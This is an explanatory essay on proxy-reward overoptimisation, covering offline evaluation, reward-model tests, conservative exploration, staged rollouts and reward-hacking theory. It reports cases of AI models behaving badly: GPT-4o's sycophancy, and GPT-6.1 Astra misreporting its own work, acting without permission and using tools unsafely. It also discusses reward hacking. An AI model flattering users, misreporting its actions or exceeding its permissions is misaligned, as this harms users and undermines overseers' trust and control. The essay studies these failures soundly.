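The guarantee also covers only one test. If a developer tests 20 policies on the same data, all of them worse than the baseline, and each test has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of approving at least one is 64%. Picking the policy with the best offline estimate is again optimisation against a noisy proxy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) addresses this by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

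When data were scarce, the search tended to find candidates that did very well on the first part of the data and failed on the second. Limiting how far a candidate could move from the initial policy reduced this problem. In the experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well below the permitted 5%. All these guarantees assume that users behave as they did when the company recorded the data. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only approximate when behaviour changes, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses similar bounds to decide what a system may try on live users.

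### Accurate estimates of the wrong reward

These methods estimate the average of whatever reward was logged. If the log contains clicks, a perfect estimator with full coverage and unlimited data will give the new policy's exact click rate but won't show whether readers are better informed. An offline test guards against overoptimisation only if it uses the true reward or something closer to it than the proxy.

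Sometimes such a measure exists but arrives too late to train on. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. The company wanted to choose the push notification most likely to lead each user to a purchase or booking, but this might happen weeks later, so it trained its policy on a signal available soon after sending. The company can test that signal before relying on it by using old logs, in which the later outcomes are known.

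Lee and colleagues recommend five checks in a fixed order. A candidate has to pass the earlier ones before anyone looks at its estimated gain.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Do actions with a higher average proxy reward also have better average outcomes? |
| Tool-fit | Does adapting to each user beat sending everyone the single best message? |
| Learnability | Can the policy learn from this proxy, and quickly enough? |
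| Off-policy hygiene | Is the log large enough to show a plausible gain, with a correctly computed interval? |
| Delay budgeting | How long must the company wait before it can trust the results? |

The alignment check compares averages for each action because a correlation across individual events can be misleading. Lee and colleagues showed this with an artificial case that had a known answer. The proxy was the true outcome plus noise and a bonus that depended on the action, with the largest bonus for the worst action. The rank correlation between the proxy and the outcome was +0.77 across individual events, but −1.0 across the averages for the five actions. A policy that optimised the proxy chose the worst action, and its true success rate was 50% below that of random choice and 67% below that of the best action.

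An example with made-up bonuses makes it easier to see how both correlations can hold at once. The true success rates below cover the same range as those in the experiment.

| Action | True success rate | Bonus | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 25% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| E | 30% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A success adds one point to the proxy reward, and the bonuses differ by at most 0.4, so events with a high proxy reward are mostly successes. But the policy can choose only the action, not whether it succeeds, and ranking the actions by average proxy reward exactly reverses their ranking by success rate. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a measure rises with the outcome in individual cases, yet an intervention that raises the measure makes the outcome worse. It is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's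 causal form of Goodhart's law, since the proxy is correlated with success but doesn't cause it.

An artificial case shows only that the failure is possible. Lee and colleagues also produced it with public data on seven types of forest, treating each type as an action and a correct classification as success. The proxy was a classifier's confidence. They then gave rare types extra weight in training, which is a common adjustment. As they increased its strength from 0 to 4, the policy's true success rate fell from 50% above that of the best single action to 83% below it.

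Lee and colleagues present this as a success for the alignment check, because the correlation across actions turned clearly negative while the one across events was still slightly positive. But at strength 2, the correlation across actions was still +0.21 even though the policy was already 27% worse than the best single action. A negative correlation is a good reason to reject a proxy, but a positive one is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe. Lee and colleagues treat a pass only as permission to run a live test.

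The evidence from Thumbtack's own notifications is suggestive but weak. The same-day signal used in training correlated positively with purchases and bookings across users, but the correlation across the five or so messages was about −0.8. Five messages in random order would produce a correlation at least this negative about one time in fifteen. The company later tested a reward that the checks had favoured and found no overall gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to messages that were too alike for the choice among them to matter much. They did not compare that reward with the original one in a randomised trial, which would have been the decisive test.

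Their results on intervals are more solid. On about 10,000 real records from a fashion retailer's website, the direct method put the click rate of a second policy between 0.438% and 0.474%, but the actual rate was 0.420%. The weighting methods' intervals included the actual rate but were about 20 times wider. They spanned about 0.8 percentage points, nearly twice the rate itself, so they would be almost no use to a developer with a log of that size.

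A fixed log also gives little idea of how a policy will learn once it is live. In another constructed case, two proxies pointed to the same best actions, but one was available for every event and the other for only a tenth of them. Ordinary offline estimates rated them equally. When Lee and colleagues fed the log to a learning policy one step at a time, the policy trained on the more frequent proxy led early on by as much as 50 percentage points.

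### Testing a reward model before training against it

Importance weighting is rarely practical for long replies from language models. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can end up tens of nats or more from the base policy, and at that distance even a billion recorded replies give an effective sample size below one. Developers usually test the reward model instead. A benchmark supplies prompts with several replies each, at least one known to be better than the rest. The reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives a better reply the highest score. This test takes minutes, whereas finding out what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model takes a full training run.

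How well a reward model's score on recorded data predicts the results of optimising against it depends on how hard the developer optimises. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct reply and three wrong ones. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies on standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on these tests, which is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for this purpose, but best-of-16 sampling is light optimisation, at 1.8 nats or less.

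The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but among those that scored between about 50 and 68, the trained policies were nearly equally good. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies, mainly because they came from a different base model than the policy did or had been trained on comparisons from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They reported the best version of each policy reached during training, so their results do not show which reward models would have led to the steepest decline afterwards.

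Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed such a decline in their paper *R-Align*. They compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. The models' accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers then used each model as the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

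Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained against such a model may learn to write lists. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model. Across all the reward models they tried, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A score that counted a choice as correct only when its reasons were also sound correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

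Those figures probably exaggerate the contrast. They cover only a handful of reward models, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons, and on one benchmark the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. Other studies have still found accuracy to be a weak guide to policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between the two. For reward models that adapt to individual users, the best of three benchmarks in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with results from PPO.

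Coverage is again part of the explanation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, while benchmarks usually contain replies from other models. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same high reward to all four answers in each group it scored during training, leaving the policy little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters separated the answers better and produced the best policy. The researchers examined only eight groups of answers per judge, but their advice to choose a judge by the policy it produces also follows from the other studies.

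Some newer methods try to predict more of the outcome without a full training run. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the trained policy's performance better than its average does. *PoEM* (2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to predict what training on a new one would produce. When it combined five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family, its prediction was closer to the actual trained policy than a second training run was on 325 of 347 prompts. This was a favourable case, because all the reward models had learned from the same comparisons. A developer could inspect the predicted outputs for signs of reward hacking before running the training, but someone would still have to judge whether the outputs were good.

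That judgement may have the same faults as the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers commonly evaluate a reward model by asking people to rate the policy it produces, and the reward model also learned from human approval, so the test tends to miss the same mistakes. An offline test is more informative when it uses different evidence, such as later outcomes.

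## The case for limited trials and staged rollouts

Recorded data contain nothing about actions that the old policy never took, and little about how people's behaviour changes once they deal with a new policy every day. Some errors therefore appear only in live use. Supporters of limited trials accept that nobody can know whether a policy is safe until real users are exposed to it, so they argue for starting with few users and adding more as the evidence grows.

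Developers apply this idea when they cap exploration in systems that keep learning while they serve users, and companies do so when they release finished products in stages.

### Capping the loss against a baseline

The bandit problem is the simplest setting for studying exploration. In each round, the system takes one of several actions and receives the reward for that action only. If it always takes the action with the best average reward so far, it may never discover a better one. It therefore has to try other actions, some of which will be worse. The risk of choosing a worse action is greatest at the start, when the system has the least information about the rewards.

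A conservative bandit algorithm limits what these trials can cost. It needs a baseline policy with a known average reward, which a company can usually estimate from its records. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, state the rule as follows. After every round t,

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's expected reward over the same t rounds,

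where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The rule must hold with high probability at every round, so the algorithm cannot lose heavily in the first week and make up for it later.

Suppose the baseline succeeds 10% of the time and α is 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds the baseline would produce 1,000 successes, so the algorithm may lose 50. An action that always fails loses a tenth of a success per trial, so the algorithm can run 500 trials of it. It can run 1,000 trials of an action that succeeds half as often as the baseline. A flat cap of 5% of traffic would allow 500 trials in both cases.

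The algorithm has no advance information about how bad an action is, so it makes each choice in two steps. It first calculates the highest success rate that the data make plausible for each action and picks the action with the highest figure as its candidate, a method known as upper confidence bound (UCB). An action with few trials often becomes the candidate because its range of plausible rates is wide.

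The algorithm then checks whether the rule would still hold if the new actions were as bad as the data allow. It adds the baseline's known reward for the rounds in which it played the baseline to a lower bound on the reward from all other rounds, including the next one. It plays the candidate if the total is high enough and the baseline otherwise.

In the example, the rule requires 0.095 successes per round. A baseline round yields 0.1, which adds 0.005 to a reserve. An untried action might yield nothing, so a trial of it uses 0.095 of the reserve, and the algorithm has to play the baseline 19 times to build up that much. Trials use less of the reserve as the lower bound on the action's success rate rises, and once that bound reaches 9.5%, they use none.

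### The price of uncertainty

Garcelon and colleagues found that earlier algorithms of this kind often play the baseline for a very long time before they explore. To find out why, they simulated a standard UCB algorithm, a conservative one, and an idealised conservative one that could check the rule exactly instead of relying on lower bounds. The idealised version did almost as well as standard UCB, while the non-idealised conservative version did much worse. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from not knowing whether the algorithm was keeping to the rule, rather than from the rule itself.

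A rough calculation shows how much the width of the bound matters. Suppose a new action succeeds 11% of the time. After k trials, a simple 95% lower bound on its success rate is typically about 0.11 − 0.51/√k. The algorithm needs a reserve of k times the gap between 0.095 and this bound, or 0.51√k − 0.015k. This reserve peaks at about 4.4 successes, after roughly 290 trials, and takes about 880 baseline rounds to build. Doubling the margin of error would quadruple the peak and raise the number of baseline rounds needed to about 3,500. Real algorithms need wider margins than this because their bounds have to hold at every round, not just once.

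Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. First, their algorithm uses the rewards it received to bound the total reward from past trials directly, which gives a tighter bound than adding up estimates of each action's value. Second, when the most promising action fails the check, the algorithm takes the most promising one that passes instead of immediately returning to the baseline. It did better than earlier algorithms on simulated problems and on problems built from real data, although its worst-case guarantee is no stronger.

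A strict cap can also slow learning. That guarantee limits the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Caution adds a one-off amount to this limit, roughly proportional to 1/α², that does not grow with the number of rounds. A company that halves the loss it will tolerate may therefore lose about four times as much reward to slower learning.

A company can loosen the rule by enforcing it only at checkpoints, such as every few days. The algorithm can then explore more freely and recover before the next checkpoint. Garcelon and colleagues show that the rule holds the algorithm back less as checkpoints become rarer, but users have less protection between them.

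### Why many-step problems are harder

In many real systems, unlike in a bandit problem, today's action changes tomorrow's options. For example, an online shop might raise sales for a week by sending each customer several messages a day, until many customers block the messages. Going back to the old policy of one message a week will not reach those customers.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues studied this harder case in a second paper, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An action that looks safe based on its immediate reward can still lead to a state from which the algorithm can no longer satisfy the rule. Playing the baseline may not rebuild the reserve, because the baseline then starts from a state it might never have reached by itself.

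Even stating the rule is difficult. The simplest version compares the algorithm's rewards with those the baseline would have received, but the best possible policy could break that rule through bad luck. Comparing long-run averages ignores how badly a policy may do at first. A third version would average over every way the learning process might have gone, but the company sees only one run, so it cannot estimate that average well.

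Garcelon and colleagues compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies the algorithm has used with that of using the baseline from the same starting point. If the task is split into episodes that all begin in the same state, this reduces to the bandit rule, with an episode in place of a round. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible models of how the world responds to its actions. It finds the policy that looks best under the most favourable model, but runs it only if it satisfies the rule under pessimistic assumptions. They prove that the algorithm keeps to the rule with high probability and still learns efficiently.

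The proof assumes that every policy will eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This is reasonable for a thermostat, but not for a shop whose customers leave for good or a software agent that can delete files. The theory is therefore least useful where mistakes can be permanent, which is where a developer would most want to limit exploration.

### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

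Conservative bandits allow a small loss to gain information. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* describes a stricter approach, the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which deploys a new policy to users only after it passes an offline check.

At the start, the baseline policy serves all users and SEA learns a new policy from the resulting log. After each record, SEA uses off-policy estimators to compute a lower bound on the new policy's average reward and an upper bound on that of the policy in use. It switches to the new policy when the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. The new policy then serves users and adds its actions to the log. Some of these will be actions the baseline rarely took, so the log gradually includes more data on them and can support further changes of policy.

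This test is demanding. If the estimate from the log is that the current policy's success rate lies between 9.4% and 10.6%, a new policy estimated at 11%, plus or minus half a point, fails because its lower bound of 10.5% is below the current policy's upper bound of 10.6%.

A worse policy can take over only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Each is wrong with probability at most δ, so the chance of a bad switch at each check is at most 2δ. The experiments set δ at 0.05, which guarantees a correct decision at least 90% of the time. However, this guarantee applies to each check separately, and SEA runs a check after every record. In practice, the bounds are usually much wider than they need to be. In tests on text classification and document retrieval, SEA did not fall below the baseline, and it learned better policies than methods that use only a fixed log.

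Many companies already deploy a new policy whenever it does well on held-out data. SEA adds a formal guarantee to this practice and a faster way to compute the bounds. But it cannot try anything the log does not yet support, so it may take a very long time to adopt a better action that the baseline almost never takes.

### Guarantees about the measured reward

Like offline tests, both approaches cover only the reward that the company measures. If a news site uses clicks as its reward, and a policy that writes sensational headlines attracts more clicks, a conservative algorithm will give that policy more traffic.

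The same is true in Gans's three-output example. The base policy has a mean proxy reward of 0.552, and the harmful third output has a proxy reward of 0.64, so a conservative rule based on the proxy would place no limit on the third output. If the company could apply the rule to the true reward, with α at 0.05, the algorithm could lose at most 0.037 per round on average. The third output loses 0.343 each round it is used, so the algorithm could produce it in at most 11% of rounds.

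A news site might train its policy on clicks but cap the loss in subscription renewals. Renewal data arrives slowly, and until then the algorithm would have to assume the worst about its trials and explore very little. This also limits what the company can learn about the errors in using clicks as a proxy.

### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout needs no learning algorithm. A company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with users still on the old one. If the results are acceptable, it increases the share. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, NeurIPS 2023) describes how common staged rollouts are. Apple's App Store can release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, and Google's app store lets developers set their own schedule.

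Each stage is usually an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, because volunteers or staff may differ from other users in ways that affect the results. The comparison is most precise when half of the users have each version, so Li and colleagues treat 50% as the target for the testing phase. The company then either releases the update to everyone or withdraws it.

The company also needs a stopping rule, which might end the rollout when estimated losses reach a set amount. Companies often add guardrail metrics, such as complaints, crashes or cancelled accounts, which the update is not meant to improve but must not make worse. Guardrails are especially important when the update was trained on a proxy, because a flawed policy may raise the proxy while damaging something else.

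Stopping a rollout is useful only if the company can return to the old version, so engineers have to keep that version running or ready to run. A rollback prevents further exposure but does not undo harm that has already happened. A developer who has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot roll the model back.

A slow rollout makes most users wait for a good update, and these delays add up for a company that releases thousands of features a year. Li and colleagues observe that company guidelines on how fast to roll out updates are often vague and improvised.

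### Setting each stage from a loss budget

Their method replaces these guidelines with a calculation. The company chooses a loss budget for the whole rollout and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between what users of the new version did and what they would have done with the old one. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the method estimates it from the users who still have the old version.

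Before each stage, the method combines prior expectations with the results so far to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible effect of the update. It then finds the largest group that keeps the risk of exhausting the remaining budget below that stage's limit. With normal distributions, this requires solving a quadratic equation. The stage limits combine to give the overall risk, so five stages with a 1% risk each give a total risk of about 4.9%.

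For example, a company's old version succeeds with 10% of users. The company is willing to lose 500 successes and accepts a 1% risk at each stage. Before the trial, it expects no change from the update, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If it treats the old version's rate as known exactly, it can give the update to about 4,280 users in the first stage. The size of the second stage depends on the results of the first.

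| Success rate in the first stage | Successes lost so far | Largest second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | None (86 gained) | Half of all users |
| 10% | 0 | 45,000 users |
| 8% | 86 | 12,900 users |
| 5% | 214 | 4,400 users |
| 2% | 342 | 1,600 users |

If the update appears harmless, the second stage can be ten times as large as the first, mainly because the company is now much less uncertain about the effect. The method still allows a second stage, though a smaller one, if the update is clearly harmful, because it is designed to stay within the budget, not to stop at the first bad result. It sets the group size to zero when it estimates that the budget is used up, so a company that wants to stop earlier needs a separate rule.

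The size of the first stage depends on a guess about the range of possible effects. If the company had assumed a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, the same calculation would have allowed about 21,000 users. An overconfident company could therefore lose much of its budget before it has any evidence. When a company has no good prior information, Li and colleagues recommend assuming a very wide range, which makes the first stage small.

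The method provably keeps to the chosen risk when outcomes follow the assumed normal model. When they don't, it does so approximately, as long as the groups are large enough for their averages to be roughly normally distributed. The method also assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's results. This may fail in a marketplace or a social network, where users of the new version interact with users of the old one.

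### Harms too rare to appear in a small stage

A loss budget works on averages, so it can easily miss a serious harm that affects very few people. Suppose a new chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. If a rollout stage has 10,000 users, the chance that nobody in it is harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

| Users in the stage | Chance that the harm does not appear |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
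| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

If a rollout stage with n users produces no cases of a harm, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For 10,000 users, this limit is three in 10,000, so the stage could miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. In April 2025 OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, the same harm would affect 50,000 people.

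The table also assumes that the company would recognise a single case. Many harms, such as a mental-health crisis, also occur among people who use the old version. If 10 in every 10,000 users would have had a crisis anyway and the new version raises this to 11, the company would need more than 1.6 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harms that build up over months are even harder to detect, because most stages last only days or weeks.

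Small stages are good for catching large, common and fast problems. To catch rare ones, a company has to rely on reading individual complaints, testers who look for them deliberately, and continued monitoring after the full release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after it passed offline tests and a small live trial, but had to withdraw it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer OpenAI post three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests.

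OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to make better use of users' saved information and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

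OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the new model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agreeable reply scores one point less than a frank one on the primary signal but two points more on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.4 points. Lowering the primary signal's weight to 73% still leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.19. Three changes of that size lower the weight to 59%, and the agreeable reply wins by 0.23. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed the problem.

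OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk to each new model, did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

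OpenAI therefore chose to trust good figures over the doubts of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

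The A/B test probably failed because it was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the model had learned to earn good ratings by agreeing with people, this flaw would look like an improvement in a test based partly on those ratings. A larger trial would have measured the same thing more precisely. OpenAI needed a different measure, and the testers' impressions were the closest it had.

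The episode supports the claim that live use can expose errors that formal tests miss. It is weaker evidence that those errors show only in live use, since some testers had sensed a problem beforehand. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people over those few days, but it might have delayed the discovery if the company needed a large volume of feedback to see the problem clearly. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the model's behaviour changed or how much each reward signal contributed, and it described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

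OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process, and hands-on testing carries more weight.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
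- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The earlier post also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. This would bring the proxy closer to the true reward, but long-term satisfaction takes time to measure, as subscription renewals do.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 and decided the other way, scrapping the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zeff's *Wall Street Journal* report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes carried on with a task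 without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said model development had to be safe both inside the company and after release. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

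In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used its deception tests more to track overall progress than to block releases. By September 2026, poor results on such tests were enough for it to stop a more capable model. The company had promised to do this after the GPT-4o episode, but growing concern across the industry about the behaviour of AI agents may have mattered as much. The decision is evidence of how a company can act on a warning, but not necessarily of overoptimisation, since a model may become more deceptive for reasons other than a flawed reward.

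The case also complicates the argument for learning from live use, because internal tests found the problems before the public had access. OpenAI now treats use by its own staff as a stage that needs its own checks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI had already required the earlier GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

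The public release of GPT-6 Astra was also staged, but early users were chosen by trust rather than at random. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers following within days. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities. Selecting users this way reduces the risk of misuse, but their experience is a less reliable guide than a random sample's to how the model will behave with everyone else.

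Limiting the number of users also limits harm less reliably when the system is an agent that can act on its surroundings. A loss budget depends on a limit to how much harm each exposure can do. One click on a bad headline does a news site very little harm, and 500 such clicks do 500 times as much. But an agent with access to a company's files or payment systems could do serious damage in a single session, and even the smallest first stage of a rollout includes at least one session.

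## The case that no fixed limit is enough

Divergence budgets, traffic caps and loss budgets limit the damage a flawed proxy can do, but they don't correct the proxy. Several theoretical results suggest that these limits cannot work indefinitely, because the true reward can eventually fall if the proxy stays fixed while optimisation keeps getting stronger. In some models it falls without bound. How much these results matter in practice depends on the models' assumptions, some of which are strong.

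### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the two rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

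| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No two sets of rooms have opposite rankings |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy, but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms is always worth more |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

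A proxy can therefore safely leave out some details, but only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose the robot can also choose at random whether to clean each room, and consider the rewards in the first row. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 on both rewards. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.0 on the true reward. The first policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so the pair is hackable.

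Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise freely, some change of policy always raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are rewards that give every policy the same value and proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, as in Karwowski and colleagues' work. An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small change of policy moves forwards along the proxy's direction and backwards along the true reward's.

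The proof requires only that policies can vary slightly in every direction, so it also covers smaller sets of policies, such as all those whose proxy reward is close to the maximum. The same reasoning applies to a divergence budget. If the base policy gives every action some probability, even a budget of 0.01 nats allows a small change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A tighter budget makes the possible changes smaller but does not make the proxy unhackable.

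Unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only keep that order, reverse it or rank them equally, so no interesting unhackable proxy is possible. Even the corrected theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists, which is little help to a developer who has to learn one from data.

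*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard met only by proxies equivalent to the true reward is too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy and a true reward as hackable even if the two disagree only about a policy with low proxy reward and very high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Training is unlikely to find that policy, and missing it does no harm. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The theorem is good evidence that a proxy cannot guarantee safety by itself, but it does not show how often training goes wrong or how bad the result is.

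### Proxies that leave out part of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which optimisation is certain to do harm. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy covers only some of these attributes. Once an optimiser has used up any spare resources, it can raise the proxy further only by taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits.

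Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of all four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

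The table shows this example from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being. Optimisation shifts resources evenly towards the two attributes in the proxy, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
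| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true reward rises at first because revenue and engagement are easy to improve when there is little of either. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and ends below its starting value. An incomplete proxy is therefore enough to produce the usual rise and fall, even without noise or unfamiliar outputs.

In the table the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no upper limit under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the attributes contribute separately to people's utility and to the use of resources, diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition. This means that the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero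 as an attribute grows, and the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never fall below some minimum. Under these conditions the result holds for any proxy that omits at least one attribute.

Including every attribute does not fully solve the problem, because the proxy may still weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies agents that value everything people care about, but weight those things differently than people do. The accompanying summary, *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of a restaurant's purchasing agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, full optimisation produces as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction entirely. In general, some such proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nothing can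 improve without something else getting worse. This is a milder failure than omitting an attribute, because the agent never gives up satisfaction without getting more meals in return.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

If incomplete proxies are dangerous, a developer might try to write a complete one. In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved a lower bound on how much information such a proxy needs. They revised their definition of catastrophe that November in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), but the earlier definition makes the bound easier to follow.

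The March model deals with outcome-based (or consequentialist) objectives, which score outcomes instead of individual actions. An outcome is a whole future history of the agent's observations. The designer fixes a proxy reward for every outcome in advance. The agent knows exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The model compares the agent's performance with two reference values:

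- The contemporary value is the expected true reward of the best policy that someone could choose without knowing the details of the environment or the true reward. In a world that already works fairly well, doing very little might be such a policy.
- The primordial value is the expected true reward if the fully capable agent optimises a proxy that contains no information about what people want.

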